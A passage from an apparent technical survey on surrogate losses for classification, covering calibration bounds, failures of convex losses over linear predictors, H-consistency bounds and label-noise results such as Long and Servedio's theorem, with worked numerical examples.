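For the exponential loss, setting the derivative of $\eta e^{-a} + (1-\eta)e^{a}$ to zero gives $e^{2a} = \eta/(1-\eta)$. The minimum is $2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$, which equals $\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$, so $\psi(\theta) = 1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$.

| Loss | Best score | $\psi(\theta)$ | Largest excess error when excess surrogate risk is 0.01 |
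|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $+1$ or $-1$ | $\theta$ | 0.01 |
| Squared | $2\eta-1$ | $\theta^2$ | 0.10 |
| Exponential | $\frac12\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 0.14 |
| Logistic | $\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ | at least $\theta^2/2$ | 0.14 |

The logistic entry follows from a bound of Zhang's. (An early conference paper, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, in *Large margin classifiers*, lists $\psi(\theta) = \theta$ for the logistic loss, which would put it level with the hinge. That is a mistake.)

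To guarantee an excess error of at most one percentage point, a learner has to reduce its excess risk to 0.01 for the hinge loss, 0.0001 for the squared loss and 0.00005 for the exponential loss. The shape of $\psi$ matters more than these exact numbers, which depend on the scale of each loss, since doubling a loss doubles its excess risk without changing any prediction.

The difference comes from the curvature of the loss at zero. When $\eta$ is close to one half, the best score under a smooth, curved loss is close to zero, and expanding $C_\eta$ to second order gives

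$$\psi(\theta) \approx \frac{\varphi'(0)^2}{2\,\varphi''(0)}\,\theta^2.$$

This formula gives $\theta^2$ for squared loss and $\theta^2/2$ for the exponential and logistic losses. The hinge loss is linear near zero, so the formula doesn't apply to it and its transform is linear.

### Langford's case for the hinge

Langford reached the same ranking with a shorter argument in *Optimal Proxy Loss for Classification*. He uses labels 0 and 1, restricts the prediction $f$ to the range from 0 to 1, and has the classifier output 1 when $f$ is at least 0.5. He then imagines an adversary who chooses both the true probabilities and $f$. The adversary's best strategy is to give label 1 a probability of $0.5-\varepsilon$ and set $f = 0.5$. The classifier then outputs 1, which is wrong with probability $0.5+\varepsilon$. Label 0 would be wrong with probability $0.5-\varepsilon$, so the excess error is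 $2\varepsilon$.

The excess squared loss here is only $\varepsilon^2$. Langford gives the excess hinge loss as $\varepsilon$, which is actually the excess absolute error $|y-f|$. His printed formula for the hinge loss gives $2\varepsilon$, but the factor of two doesn't affect the argument. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a learner can be within 0.0025 of the lowest squared loss and still make ten percentage points more errors than necessary. Langford therefore preferred the hinge loss.

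Langford ruled out log loss for a different reason. With squared or hinge loss, clipping every prediction to the range from 0 to 1 does not increase the loss, and it bounds the loss on each example. The standard bounds on how many examples a learner needs then apply. Log loss is unbounded even within that range, so the same bounds require further assumptions, and he concluded that optimising it can be unstable.

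Minimising log loss can select the model that makes more errors when the choice of models is restricted. In Zhang's example, a coin lands heads 99.9% of the time, and a learner must choose between a model in which heads is certain and one in which heads has a probability of 10%. When predicting the next toss, the first model is wrong once in a thousand tosses and the second is wrong 999 times. But a single tail makes the first model's log loss infinite. The chance of at least one tail is 63% in a thousand tosses and rises towards 100% with more, so a learner with plenty of data will almost certainly choose the second model. This doesn't contradict calibration, because a learner free to choose any probability would have chosen 99.9%. The problem is also less severe for logistic regression with scores of moderate size, since the logistic loss on a misclassified example grows only in proportion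 to the score.

Langford knew of no surrogate quantitatively better than the hinge and left the question open. One reader suggested looking for the convex loss closest to the 0-1 loss and guessed that it would be the hinge. The reply was that this seemed right but nobody had yet proved it definitively. Another reader objected that the discussion assumed a surrogate must lie above the 0-1 loss. Without that assumption, the best convex loss might be a straight line such as $0.5 - cm$ for some small positive $c$. A straight line has no minimum, so in practice one would have to cut it off at some floor. That makes it a hinge again, up to shifting and scaling, which don't change the optimisation. The theory partly supports this reader, because calibration depends on the slope of the loss at zero and not on its height, although one can always scale a calibrated loss until it lies above the 0-1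 loss.

A third objection was that the surrogate need not be convex. A reader pointed to SavageBoost, a boosting method that uses the nonconvex Savage loss. The S-shaped loss $1-\tanh(m)$ has the same transform as the hinge, $\psi(\theta)=\theta$, so the hinge's linear bound does not depend on convexity. The difficulty is in optimising a nonconvex surrogate, because the sum over many examples can have several valleys even if the loss on each example has only one.

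*Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) gives one answer to which convex loss is closest to the 0-1 loss. It considers proper losses, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. Any such loss is a weighted mixture of simpler losses, each of which penalises only predictions on the wrong side of some threshold. The 0-1 loss puts all its weight on the threshold one half. A proper loss that is convex in the predicted probability can't do this. At a threshold of 0.9, for example, it must put at least 56% of the weight it puts at one half. The closest convex loss puts as little weight as allowed on every threshold other than one half. But for small $\theta$ its excess loss still grows like $\theta^2$, so by Langford's criterion it is no better than squared loss.

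### Smooth losses with linear bounds

The hinge loss can be slower to minimise than a smooth convex loss because it has a corner. After $T$ steps of descent, the gap between a learner's surrogate risk and the minimum shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$ for the hinge, but can shrink like $1/T$ for the smooth loss. This advantage disappears when we convert surrogate risk into error, because the conversion usually takes a square root for smooth losses, which turns $1/T$ into $1/\sqrt T$. A loss that was both smooth and straight around zero would avoid the square root and keep the faster rate.

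Researchers long suspected that no convex loss could be smooth and also give a bound on error that is linear in the risk. Frongillo and Waggoner proved that the bound is square-root at best for any loss that is smooth and strongly curved near the relevant point. In *Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses*, Cao, Bao and colleagues (2025) showed that giving up this curvature makes a linear bound possible for a smooth convex loss. Their method covers every true loss with finitely many possible predictions and labels, not just the 0-1 loss. It builds the structure of the true loss into the surrogate and needs a special rule for turning scores into predictions.

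Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, give explicit formulas. One of their losses is

$$\varphi(m) = \begin{cases} 1 + 2\log 2 - m & \text{if } m \le 1,\\ 2\log\!\big(1+e^{\,1-m}\big) & \text{if } m > 1.\end{cases}$$

This loss is a straight line up to margin 1 and a logistic tail after it, with the same height and slope where they meet. It resembles a hinge loss with a smoothed corner. The linear bound follows from the straight part. If $\eta > \frac12$ and the score is 1, both possible margins, $1$ and $-1$, are on that part, so the expected loss is $\varphi(0) - \theta$. The minimum can't be higher than that, so $\psi(\theta) \ge \theta$.

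The guarantee weakens as the straight part gets shorter. If the straight part only covers margins from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, the excess error is at most $1/\tau$ times the excess surrogate risk. Mohri and Zhong computed both quantities exactly for a biased coin whose probability of heads ranged from 0.5001 to 0.6. For $\tau$ between 0.1 and 5, the excess error was proportional to the excess surrogate risk. At $\tau = 0.00001$, the results were the same as for the logistic loss.

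They also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after corrupting some of the labels. Classifiers trained with their loss did 2.6% better than those trained with cross-entropy. This is a modest gain on one data set, and it may come more from how the loss treats mislabelled examples than from the linear bound.

### Why clean labels help

The square root in the bound for squared loss comes from inputs where $\eta$ is close to one half. At such an input, a wrong sign adds little to the error rate and even less to the surrogate risk. The bound improves if there are few such inputs.

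The most favourable case is when no input is close to a toss-up. Suppose $\eta$ is always at most 0.25 or at least 0.75, so $\theta$ is always at least 0.5. Under squared loss, a wrong sign adds at least $\theta^2$ to the surrogate risk at that input, and $\theta^2$ is at least $\theta/2$. The excess error is therefore at most twice the excess surrogate risk. An excess surrogate risk of 0.01 guarantees an excess error of at most 0.02 instead of 0.10.

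Enno Mammen and Alexandre Tsybakov introduced a condition in 1999 that covers the cases in between. It requires that, for some constants $c$ and $\beta$ and every $t > 0$,

$$P\big(0 < |\eta(x) - \tfrac12| \le t\big) \;\le\; c\,t^\beta.$$

A larger $\beta$ means fewer ambiguous inputs. Bartlett and colleagues express the condition through the noise exponent $\alpha = \beta/(1+\beta)$ and prove that, when $\psi(\theta) = \theta^2$, the excess error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk raised to the power $1/(2-\alpha)$. When $\beta = 0$, the condition imposes no restriction and the power is 1/2, as before. The power rises to 2/3 at $\beta = 1$ and approaches 1 as $\beta$ grows. The learner benefits without knowing $\beta$. The condition doesn't improve the exponent for the hinge loss, whose bound is already linear.

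Low noise also weakens Langford's argument, because curved losses have an advantage when data are limited. Bartlett and colleagues show that, for a fairly simple convex class of predictors, the surrogate risk can approach the best value in the class at a rate of about $1/n$ with $n$ examples, compared with the usual $1/\sqrt n$. This is possible because, when the loss is strictly convex, a predictor with close to the best risk must also have losses similar to the best predictor's on individual examples, so chance differences between the two become small. The faster rate carries over to the error rate when labels are clean, but when they are noisy the square root turns $1/n$ back into $1/\sqrt n$.

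Simulations with ten features and between 10 and 10,000 examples tested the predicted rates for a family of losses with adjustable curvature. For the two losses with stronger curvature, theory predicts that the excess surrogate risk falls like $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of examples, and the results agreed very well once $n$ was large. For a flatter loss, the predicted rate is $n^{-0.7}$, and the results were compatible with it but matched less closely.

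### The minimum over all functions

In all these bounds, surrogate risk is measured relative to $R_\varphi^*$, the lowest value that any measurable function can reach. (Measurability excludes only functions too irregular for probability theory to handle.) A learner chooses from a model class, and the best member of that class may have a surrogate risk well above $R_\varphi^*$, a gap that more data and better optimisation can't close.

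The approximation error depends on the loss as well as the class. For this error to be small with squared loss, the class must contain a good approximation to $2\eta(x)-1$. With the logistic loss, it must approximate the log-odds, which are infinite wherever the label is certain. With the hinge loss, it must approximate a function that jumps between $-1$ and $+1$ wherever the more likely label changes.

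Some classes are rich enough for any distribution. In *Consistency of Support Vector Machines and Other Regularized Kernel Classifiers*, Steinwart (2005) proved that several kinds of support vector machine approach the lowest possible error rate on every classification problem as the number of examples grows. Those machines use kernels, which in effect give a linear predictor an enormous set of features. Cao and colleagues argue that the assumption is also reasonable for overparametrised models, whose many adjustable weights let them represent almost any function, though training still has to find the right weights.

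Reid and Williamson note that if a learner could choose any function and minimise exactly, every proper loss would lead to the same predicted probabilities. The choice of surrogate would then matter little. The losses give different results only when the class of functions is restricted, and which loss is best can then depend on the problem. Reid and Williamson constructed two losses and two distributions for which one loss leads to fewer errors on the first distribution and the other loss leads to fewer on the second. They conjecture that no convex proper loss is best for every class and distribution.

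The assumption also explains how the hinge loss can fail badly despite having the best possible kind of bound. In the hard cases that must exist if P ≠ NP, the halfspace that minimises the hinge loss has an error rate more than 0.48 above the best halfspace's. The bound then implies that its hinge risk is more than 0.48 above $R_\varphi^*$, even though no other halfspace has a lower hinge risk.

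## How wrong can the result be when the model is too simple?

A linear predictor that minimises a calibrated convex surrogate can misclassify almost every example, even if another linear predictor classifies almost every example correctly. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) proves this using data with only one feature.

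### Four groups of points

The table gives a numerical version of their construction. The predictor's score is $f(x) = wx$, and the last three columns give the hinge loss on a point in each group for three values of $w$.

| Share of points | $x$ | Label | Margin | $w=-1$ | $w=0$ | $w=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $-1$ | $+1$ | $-w$ | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| 45% | $-0.01$ | $-1$ | $0.01w$ | 1.01 | 1 | 0 |
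| 45% | $0.01$ | $+1$ | $0.01w$ | 1.01 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | $1$ | $-1$ | $-w$ | 0 | 1 | 101 |
| Average | | | | 0.909 | 1 | 10.1 |

(Adding a constant $b$ to the score doesn't help. The data are symmetric, so $b$ and $-b$ give the same risk, and by convexity $b=0$ is at least as good as either.)

Any positive $w$ gets the 90% of points near zero right and the distant 10% wrong, which is the best a linear rule can do. Any negative $w$ does the opposite. Between $w=-1$ and $w=100$ the average hinge loss is

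$$0.1\,(1+w) + 0.9\,(1-0.01w) = 1 + 0.091\,w,$$

so it falls as $w$ decreases, and it reaches its minimum of 0.909 at $w=-1$. The predictor that minimises the hinge loss therefore errs on 90% of the points.

This happens because distant points have more influence on $w$. Changing $w$ by 1 changes the margin of a distant point by 1 and that of a near point by only 0.01. Although there are nine times as many near points, their combined influence is $0.9\times0.01 = 0.009$, compared with 0.1 for the distant points.

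Other convex losses have the same problem. If $\varphi$ has a negative slope at zero, the slope of the average loss at $w=0$ is $0.091\,|\varphi'(0)|$, which is positive, so the minimum must be at a negative $w$. It is at about $-0.91$ for the squared loss, $-2.38$ for the exponential loss and $-3.04$ for the logistic loss. A classifier trained with the smooth loss of Mohri and Zhong also misclassifies 90% of these points.

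The same calculation gives worse examples. If a fraction $\nu$ of the points is distant and the rest are at distance $\delta$ from zero, the minimiser has the wrong sign whenever $\nu > (1-\nu)\,\delta$. With 1% of the points distant and the rest at $\pm0.001$, the best linear rule misclassifies 1% of the points, while the surrogate's minimiser misclassifies 99%. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that for every convex loss and every $\nu > 0$, the existence of a halfspace with an error rate of at most $\nu$ guarantees nothing about the minimiser's error rate.

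Calibration guarantees the right answer only when the learner can choose any function, and here the best function isn't linear. The score $401\,x\,(0.25-x^2)$ has zero hinge loss on all four groups. It is a weighted sum of $x$ and $x^3$, so a learner given $x^3$ as a second feature would still be solving a convex problem and would make no errors.

### What a margin restores

The near points in this example almost touch the boundary. Ben-David and colleagues next consider the case where a good halfspace keeps most points at some distance from its boundary. They assume that every feature vector has length at most 1, and that some weight vector of length at most $B$ gives a margin of at least 1 on all but a fraction $\nu$ of the points. The points with that margin are at least $1/B$ from the boundary.

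Under this assumption, the hinge loss has a guarantee with a short proof. The good halfspace has no hinge loss on the points with a margin of at least 1. If its scores stay between $-B$ and $B$, its loss on any other point is at most $B+1$, so its average hinge loss is at most $(B+1)\nu$. The minimiser's average is no higher, and the hinge loss is never below the 0-1 loss, so the minimiser's error rate is at most

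$$(B+1)\,\nu.$$

With $B=9$ and $\nu=1\%$, the minimiser misclassifies at most 10% of the points. The argument also works for nonlinear predictors whose scores stay in the same range. The four groups above have $B=100$ and $\nu=0.1$, so the bound is 10.1, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 1. At $B=100$, the bound is informative only if $\nu$ is below about 1%.

No convex loss can guarantee a much lower error rate. Ben-David and colleagues prove that for each one there are data on which its minimiser has an error rate of at least $(B+1)\nu/2$, or one half if that is smaller. For the hinge loss, we can see this by putting 0.2% of the points at $-1$ with label $+1$, 10% at $-0.01$ with label $-1$, and the remaining 89.8% at $0.01$ with label $+1$. The rule $f(x)=100x$ misclassifies only the 0.2%, and its average hinge loss is $0.002\times101 = 0.202$. Giving every point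 a score of 1 produces a loss of 2 on the 10% and 0 elsewhere, for an average of 0.200. This is the minimum, so the learner predicts $+1$ for every point and makes fifty times as many errors as $f(x)=100x$.

A learner that may output a nonlinear predictor can do slightly better. Ben-David and colleagues cite an algorithm by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio that improves the guarantee by a factor on the order of $\log B$. They leave open whether an efficient learner that must output a halfspace could also beat convex surrogates.

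### Squared and exponential losses

A loss that grows faster on badly misclassified points gives distant points even more influence. For the squared hinge loss, $\max(0,1-m)^2$, Ben-David and colleagues show that the worst-case error rate is at least $\nu(B-1)^2/128$, as long as this value is below one eighth. This bound grows with the square of $B$, while the hinge loss's guarantee grows only linearly. They say that ordinary squared loss behaves similarly, and that the logistic loss behaves like the hinge loss when $B$ is large.

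For the exponential loss, the worst-case error rate grows exponentially in $B$. The paper prints this bound with a factor of $e^B$, but its own general formula gives

$$\frac{\nu\,\big(e^{(B-1)/4}-1\big)}{2(e^2-1)},$$

again up to one eighth. This is still exponential, though with a much smaller exponent.

The constants are too loose to use directly. The lower bound for the squared hinge loss exceeds the hinge loss's guarantee only when $B$ is above about 131, and the limit of one eighth then restricts the comparison to $\nu$ below 0.1%. For the exponential loss, $B$ must be above about 24.

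The difference can appear much earlier than these bounds suggest. Suppose the three groups above, with $B=100$, are changed so that the distant group is one point in 10,000 and the rest of its share moves to the large group at $0.01$. The hinge loss now guarantees an error rate of at most 1.01%. Under squared loss, the rule $f(x)=100x$ has an average loss of about $0.0001\times101^2 = 1.02$, almost all of it from the single distant point, while a constant score of 0.8 averages 0.36. The best linear score under squared loss is about $0.59 + 26x$, which is positive at $-0.01$, so the learner still gets the whole 10% group wrong.

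Curved losses can have a smaller sampling error. Ben-David and colleagues argue that this advantage disappears when there are many features, because the sampling error with $n$ examples is then on the order of $B^2/n$ for both the hinge and squared losses. They say the comparison needs more care when there are few features.

All of these are worst cases, with points placed to make the result as bad as possible. On the real data for which He and Little found the best halfspace exactly, the support vector machine did only slightly worse than that halfspace.

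### When the best classifier is linear

Minimising a convex surrogate over linear predictors can fail to find the best possible classifier even when that classifier is linear. In *Some Robustness Properties of Label Cleaning*, Cheng and Duchi (2026) consider data for which some weight vector $\theta^*$ predicts the more likely label at every input, so that no classifier makes fewer errors. They show that for every nonnegative convex loss of the margin, there are such data on which minimising the surrogate over linear predictors gives a weight vector that makes more errors than $\theta^*$ and is almost at right angles to it.

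Noisy labels make this possible. A surrogate's best score usually depends on how likely a label is, so the scores that minimise it may not be linear even when the boundary is. In the following example there are two features and three equally common groups. (For each group there is also a mirror image, with the features and labels reversed, so that both classes are equally common.)

| Features | Chance of label $+1$ | Score, one label each | Score, labels cleaned |
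|---|---|---|---|
| $(0.01,\;1)$ | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| $(0.01,\;-1)$ | 60% | $-0.98$ | 1 |
| $(1,\;0)$ | 60% | 1 | 100 |

The label $+1$ is more likely in every group and the first feature is always positive, so a predictor that uses only the first feature is optimal, with an error rate of 26.7%. Minimising the hinge loss gives weights $(1, 0.99)$, which get the middle group wrong and raise the error rate to 33.3%. A much larger weight on the first feature would give the middle group a positive score, but it would also give the last group a very large one. Since 40% of the labels in that group are $-1$, the hinge loss on those examples would be too high.

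Cheng and Duchi propose collecting several independent labels for each example and training on the majority vote. If the vote is always right, every label in the table is $+1$, large positive scores incur no loss, and the hinge loss reaches zero with weights $(100, 0)$. In this example, the minimiser switches to the correct weights once the vote is wrong less than about 1.9% of the time. With 60:40 labels, that takes a little over a hundred labels per example, which would be expensive.

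They prove that the error rate approaches the lowest possible as the number of labels per example grows, under a few conditions. The class of predictors must contain an optimal classifier and every positive multiple of each of its members. Ties between the most likely labels must have probability zero. The surrogate must be calibrated, and it must approach zero as the score of the correct label pulls ahead of the others, as the hinge and logistic losses do but squared loss does not.

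These conditions exclude the four groups on a line. In that example, every point always has the same label, so a vote would change nothing, and no linear rule is optimal. When the conditions hold, cleaning labels can matter even if the model is nearly right. Cheng and Duchi also study data that follow a linear probability model except on a small fraction of inputs. They find that minimising a surrogate on single labels can miss the best linear predictor, while training on majority votes recovers it.

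### Bounds for a restricted model class

Calibration can even be a bad guide to choosing a loss for a restricted model class. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024) cites work by Long and Servedio in which minimising a calibrated loss leaves a constant error rate, while minimising an uncalibrated one brings it towards zero. The main theoretical response is a family of results called $\mathcal H$-consistency bounds, where $\mathcal H$ is the model class.

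Let $R^*_{\mathcal H}$ be the lowest error rate of any predictor in $\mathcal H$, and $R^*_{\varphi,\mathcal H}$ the lowest surrogate risk. An $\mathcal H$-consistency bound has the form

$$R(f) - R^*_{\mathcal H} + \mathcal M_{01} \;\le\; \Gamma\big(R_\varphi(f) - R^*_{\varphi,\mathcal H} + \mathcal M_\varphi\big)$$

for every $f$ in $\mathcal H$ and every distribution, where $\Gamma$ is a nondecreasing concave function, such as a multiple of the square root. It compares $f$ with the best predictors in its own class, whereas the classical bounds compare it with the best of all functions.

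The terms $\mathcal M_{01}$ and $\mathcal M_\varphi$ are called minimizability gaps. With $C_\eta(a)$ again the expected surrogate loss of a score $a$ at a single input,

$$\mathcal M_\varphi = R^*_{\varphi,\mathcal H} - \mathbb E_x\Big[\inf_{h\in\mathcal H} C_{\eta(x)}\big(h(x)\big)\Big],$$

and $\mathcal M_{01}$ is the same quantity for the 0-1 loss. The second term is the risk a learner could reach if it were allowed to use a different member of the class for each input. The gap is therefore the price of having to use one predictor everywhere. It is never negative.

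### A bound for the hinge loss

*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* works out such bounds for linear predictors and several losses. The hinge loss is the simplest case. Suppose the class consists of linear scores with a constant term that can be anything from $-1$ to $1$. At any single input, some member of the class then gives any score we like in that range, so the lowest expected hinge loss there is $2\min(\eta,1-\eta)$, the same as for unrestricted functions. The hinge loss's linear bound therefore carries over with $\Gamma(t)=t$, and substituting the definitions of the gaps turns it into

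$$R(f) \;\le\; R_\varphi(f) - \mathbb E_x\big[\min(\eta(x),\,1-\eta(x))\big].$$

This bound is tighter than the simple one, in which the error rate is at most the average hinge loss. Suppose every input has the label $+1$ with probability 0.5455. The lowest possible average hinge loss is then 0.909, and the tighter bound implies that a predictor which reaches it errs at most 45.45% of the time. That is also the lowest error rate any predictor can have on such data.

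If the constant term can only range from $-0.5$ to $0.5$, the class may be unable to give some inputs a score of size 1. A wrong sign can then produce only half as much extra hinge loss, so $\Gamma(t)$ becomes $2t$.

The four groups on a line also have a minimum hinge loss of 0.909, but their labels are certain, so the lowest expected loss at each input is zero. The gap is 0.909 for the hinge loss and 0.10 for the 0-1 loss. For the minimiser, the bound reads

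$$0.90 - 0.10 + 0.10 \;\le\; 0.909 - 0.909 + 0.909,$$

or $0.90 \le 0.909$. The bound is correct and almost tight, but it allows an error rate of 90% when 10% is possible.

### When the gap is large

Suppose training brings the surrogate risk to within $\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. The bound then implies

$$R(f) - R^*_{\mathcal H} \;\le\; \Gamma(\varepsilon) + \Gamma(\mathcal M_\varphi) - \mathcal M_{01}.$$

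More data and better optimisation can shrink $\Gamma(\varepsilon)$ towards zero, but they do not affect the other two terms. In the four-group example, those terms allow an excess error of 0.809, and the actual excess is 0.80. Mao and colleagues point out that some remainder is unavoidable, since Ben-David and colleagues had shown that perfect minimisation can fail for linear models. The gaps also remain in later refinements, such as *Enhanced H-Consistency Bounds* (2024), which adds a factor that depends on the predictor and can tighten the bound.

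In the hinge example, the new bound is the classical one in different notation. The class can reach the best score at each input taken separately, so the gap equals the approximation error, which is the lowest surrogate risk in the class minus the lowest surrogate risk of any function. In general, the gap is at most the approximation error and can be much smaller.

Suppose labels are certain, all scores must lie between $-2$ and $2$, and some predictor in the class gives every input a score of $2$ or $-2$, whichever has the correct sign. Its logistic loss is 0.127 everywhere. An unrestricted function could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the approximation error is 0.127, and the bound based on $\theta^2/2$ allows an excess error of up to 0.50. But no predictor in the class can have a loss below 0.127 at any input, so the minimizability gap is zero. The $\mathcal H$-consistency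 bound therefore correctly implies that minimising the logistic loss in this class gives a predictor that makes no errors.

The gaps also vanish when the class contains all functions, and in realizable cases, where the class contains a predictor that fits the data perfectly. Mao and colleagues consider these cases particularly relevant to large neural networks.

Mao and colleagues also use the gaps to compare losses. They prove that, for smooth losses with positive curvature at zero and classes that can produce any score at each input, $\Gamma$ grows exactly like a square root near zero. Such losses share the same rate, so they have to be compared by their gaps and constants. For $n$ possible labels, Mao and colleagues consider losses that depend on the probability $p$ the model gives to the correct label. These are log loss, $-\log p$, for $\tau=1$ and $(1-p^{\tau-1})/(\tau-1)$ for $\tau$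 between 1 and 2. A larger $\tau$ makes the gap smaller but increases $\Gamma(t)$, which is $\sqrt{2n^{\tau-1}t}$. With a thousand labels, going from $\tau=1$ to $\tau=1.5$ multiplies $\Gamma(t)$ by 5.6. Log loss is the only one of these losses whose constant does not grow with the number of labels, which Mao and colleagues suggest may partly explain its popularity.

The gap is hard to use as a diagnostic because computing it requires the true label probabilities. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* describes it as something we cannot hope to estimate. An average hinge loss of 0.909 could come from labels that are almost coin flips or from a model that is too simple. Trying a richer model class can help distinguish these cases. On the four groups, adding the feature $x^3$ brings the loss on new data down to zero, whereas if every label were $+1$ with probability 0.5455, no additional function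 of $x$ would lower it.

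## Is the convex loss to blame for the failures, or the model?

The failures in the last section came from points that no linear rule could fit, or from labels that were noisy in one group and clean in another. Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, showed that convex surrogates can fail under milder conditions. They start with data that some linear predictor classifies perfectly, and flip each label at random with the same probability $\rho < 1/2$. A rule with error rate $e$ on the original labels has error rate $\rho + (1-2\rho)e$ on the flipped ones, so a rule that made the fewest errors before the flips still does. But the flips can change which rule has the lowest surrogate loss. For every $\rho > 0$ and every convex loss in a broad family, there are data on which the linear predictor that minimises the loss on the flipped labels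 gets half of the original labels wrong.

Flipping labels at random at a fixed rate doesn't make halfspaces computationally hard to learn, so hardness can't explain this failure. It must come from minimising a convex loss over linear predictors, and researchers have since disagreed about whether to blame the loss or the linear model.

### Four points and random flips

Long and Servedio use four examples, all labelled $+1$: one at $(1, 0)$, two at $(g, -g)$ and one at $(g, 5g)$, for small $g$. The score is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. Any weights with $w_1 > 0$ and $w_2 = 0$ classify all four correctly. The last column of the table gives the scores that minimise the logistic loss when $g = 0.01$ and 10% of labels flip.

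| Point | Copies | Long and Servedio's name | Score at the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,\;0)$ | 1 | large margin | 2.32 |
| $(0.01,\;-0.01)$ | 2 | penalizer | $-0.16$ |
| $(0.01,\;0.05)$ | 1 | puller | 0.96 |

Each point has 90% positive labels, so its best score on its own would be $\log 9 \approx 2.2$. The far point's score is $w_1$, so this point keeps $w_1$ close to 2.2. The other three points have little influence on $w_1$ because their first feature is only 0.01.

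With $w_1$ near 2.2 and $w_2 = 0$, the near points have scores of about 0.02, well below the ideal. Raising $w_2$ by 1 adds 0.05 to the puller's score and subtracts 0.01 from each penalizer's. When all three scores are close to zero, equal changes in score change the loss on each point by about the same amount, so the puller's increase outweighs the penalizers' combined decrease of 0.02. The average loss keeps falling until $w_2$ reaches about 18.8, where both penalizers have negative scores and the predictor is wrong on half of the examples.

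Classifying the penalizers correctly with this $w_2$ would require $w_1$ to be above 18.8. The tenth of the far point's copies that have flipped labels would then each have a loss of about 19 instead of 2.4. Without flipped labels, increasing $w_1$ lowers the loss on every point.

In this example, a flip rate of about 1.2% is enough to make the logistic loss fail. At lower rates, it fails only if the near points are even closer to zero. Long and Servedio show by a continuity argument that for every flip rate and every loss in their family, some $g$ puts the minimum at $w_2 = (1+g)\,w_1$, where the penalizers are just on the wrong side.

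The theorem covers convex losses that never increase with the margin, have a continuous derivative that is negative at zero, and approach zero as the margin grows, such as the logistic and exponential losses. It doesn't cover the hinge loss, which has a corner, but on these four points the hinge loss has its minimum at $(1, 19.8)$, where the classifier makes the same two errors.

Long and Servedio were writing about boosting, which builds a classifier as a weighted vote of simple rules, adjusting one rule's weight at a time. AdaBoost adjusts the weights to reduce the exponential loss, and practitioners had often seen it perform badly on noisy data. The usual explanation was that the exponential loss puts too much emphasis on mislabelled examples, so other researchers had built boosting methods on convex losses that penalize large errors less, such as the logistic loss used by LogitBoost.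 The theorem implies that switching to such a loss can't remove the problem.

Stopping training early or limiting the sum of the absolute weights can't remove the failure either. Long and Servedio rotate their data so that the bad minimum lies along one axis, and boosting can then reach it in the first round. For every weight limit fixed in advance, they construct another data set on which the learner gets nearly half of the labels wrong. When the weights are limited and the features are small, all margins are close to zero, where a smooth loss is almost a straight line. Increasing the margin of a correctly classified example then lowers the loss almost as much as increasing the margin of a misclassified one by the same amount.

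They also tested a version with 21 features, each $+1$ or $-1$, in which a majority vote of the features classifies every clean example correctly. On 4,000 examples with 10% of labels flipped, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, whose loss is linear for negative margins and exponential for positive ones.

### One noise pattern that defeats every convex loss

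In a short post about the result, Long wrote that it might encourage research into noise-tolerant methods that work differently. One objection to the theorem is that Long and Servedio adjust their data to suit each loss and flip rate. *Non-Convex SGD Learns Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (Diakonikolas, Tzamos and colleagues, 2020) makes a case against convex losses that avoids this objection. It keeps the linear model and gives the features a Gaussian distribution, which is about as well behaved as data can be. An adversary may flip labels, and opt is the error rate of the best halfspace through the origin. A single pattern of flips, confined to points far from the origin, works against every convex loss that never increases with the margin. The minimiser of any such loss has an error rate of at least a constant times $\mathrm{opt}\sqrt{\log(1/\mathrm{opt})}$.

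To see why, suppose the weights point almost in the best direction, and consider the slope of the average loss as they tilt. The contributions from correctly labelled points nearly cancel, leaving a remainder proportional to the angle between the weights and the best direction. The distant flipped points all push the weights towards the same side. A convex loss is at least as steep at large negative margins as it is near zero, so their contribution to the slope grows at least in proportion to their distance. The slope can therefore be zero only once the angle is large enough for the correctly labelled points to balance the flipped ones.

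With Gaussian features, the farthest fraction opt of the points lies beyond a distance of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\mathrm{opt})}$. Multiplying this fraction by that distance gives the bound, up to constants. Distributions with more points at large distances have worse bounds, as the table from Diakonikolas and colleagues shows.

| Distribution of the features | Any convex loss: error at least | Sigmoid loss: error at most |
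|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $\mathrm{opt}\sqrt{\log(1/\mathrm{opt})}$ | $\mathrm{opt}$ |
| Log-concave (tails may fall exponentially) | $\mathrm{opt}\,\log(1/\mathrm{opt})$ | $\mathrm{opt}$ |
| Heavy-tailed, with exponent $s > 2$ | $\mathrm{opt}^{\,1-1/s}$ | $\mathrm{opt}$ |

When opt is 0.01%, the expressions in the middle column are about 3, 9 and (for $s = 3$) 22 times opt.

For Gaussian features, the convex loss increases the error only modestly. Suppose there are two features and the label is the sign of $x_2$, except that the 2% of points farthest from the origin take the sign of $x_1$. The two signs agree on half of those distant points, so the rule "sign of $x_2$" is wrong on 1% of all points, and no other line through the origin does better. Squared loss is the easiest to calculate here, although the theorem doesn't cover it because it rises again at large margins. Its minimiser is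 tilted 3 degrees from the best line and is wrong on 2.6% of the points. If only the farthest 0.02% of points take the sign of $x_1$, the best rule is wrong on 0.01% and squared loss on 0.032%. The ratio of the two error rates therefore grows very slowly, from 2.6 to 3.2 as the distant points become 100 times rarer.

Diakonikolas and colleagues replace the convex loss by a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is a smoothed version of the error count. With the weights scaled to length 1, the loss at margin $m$ is

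$$S_\sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,m/\sigma}},$$

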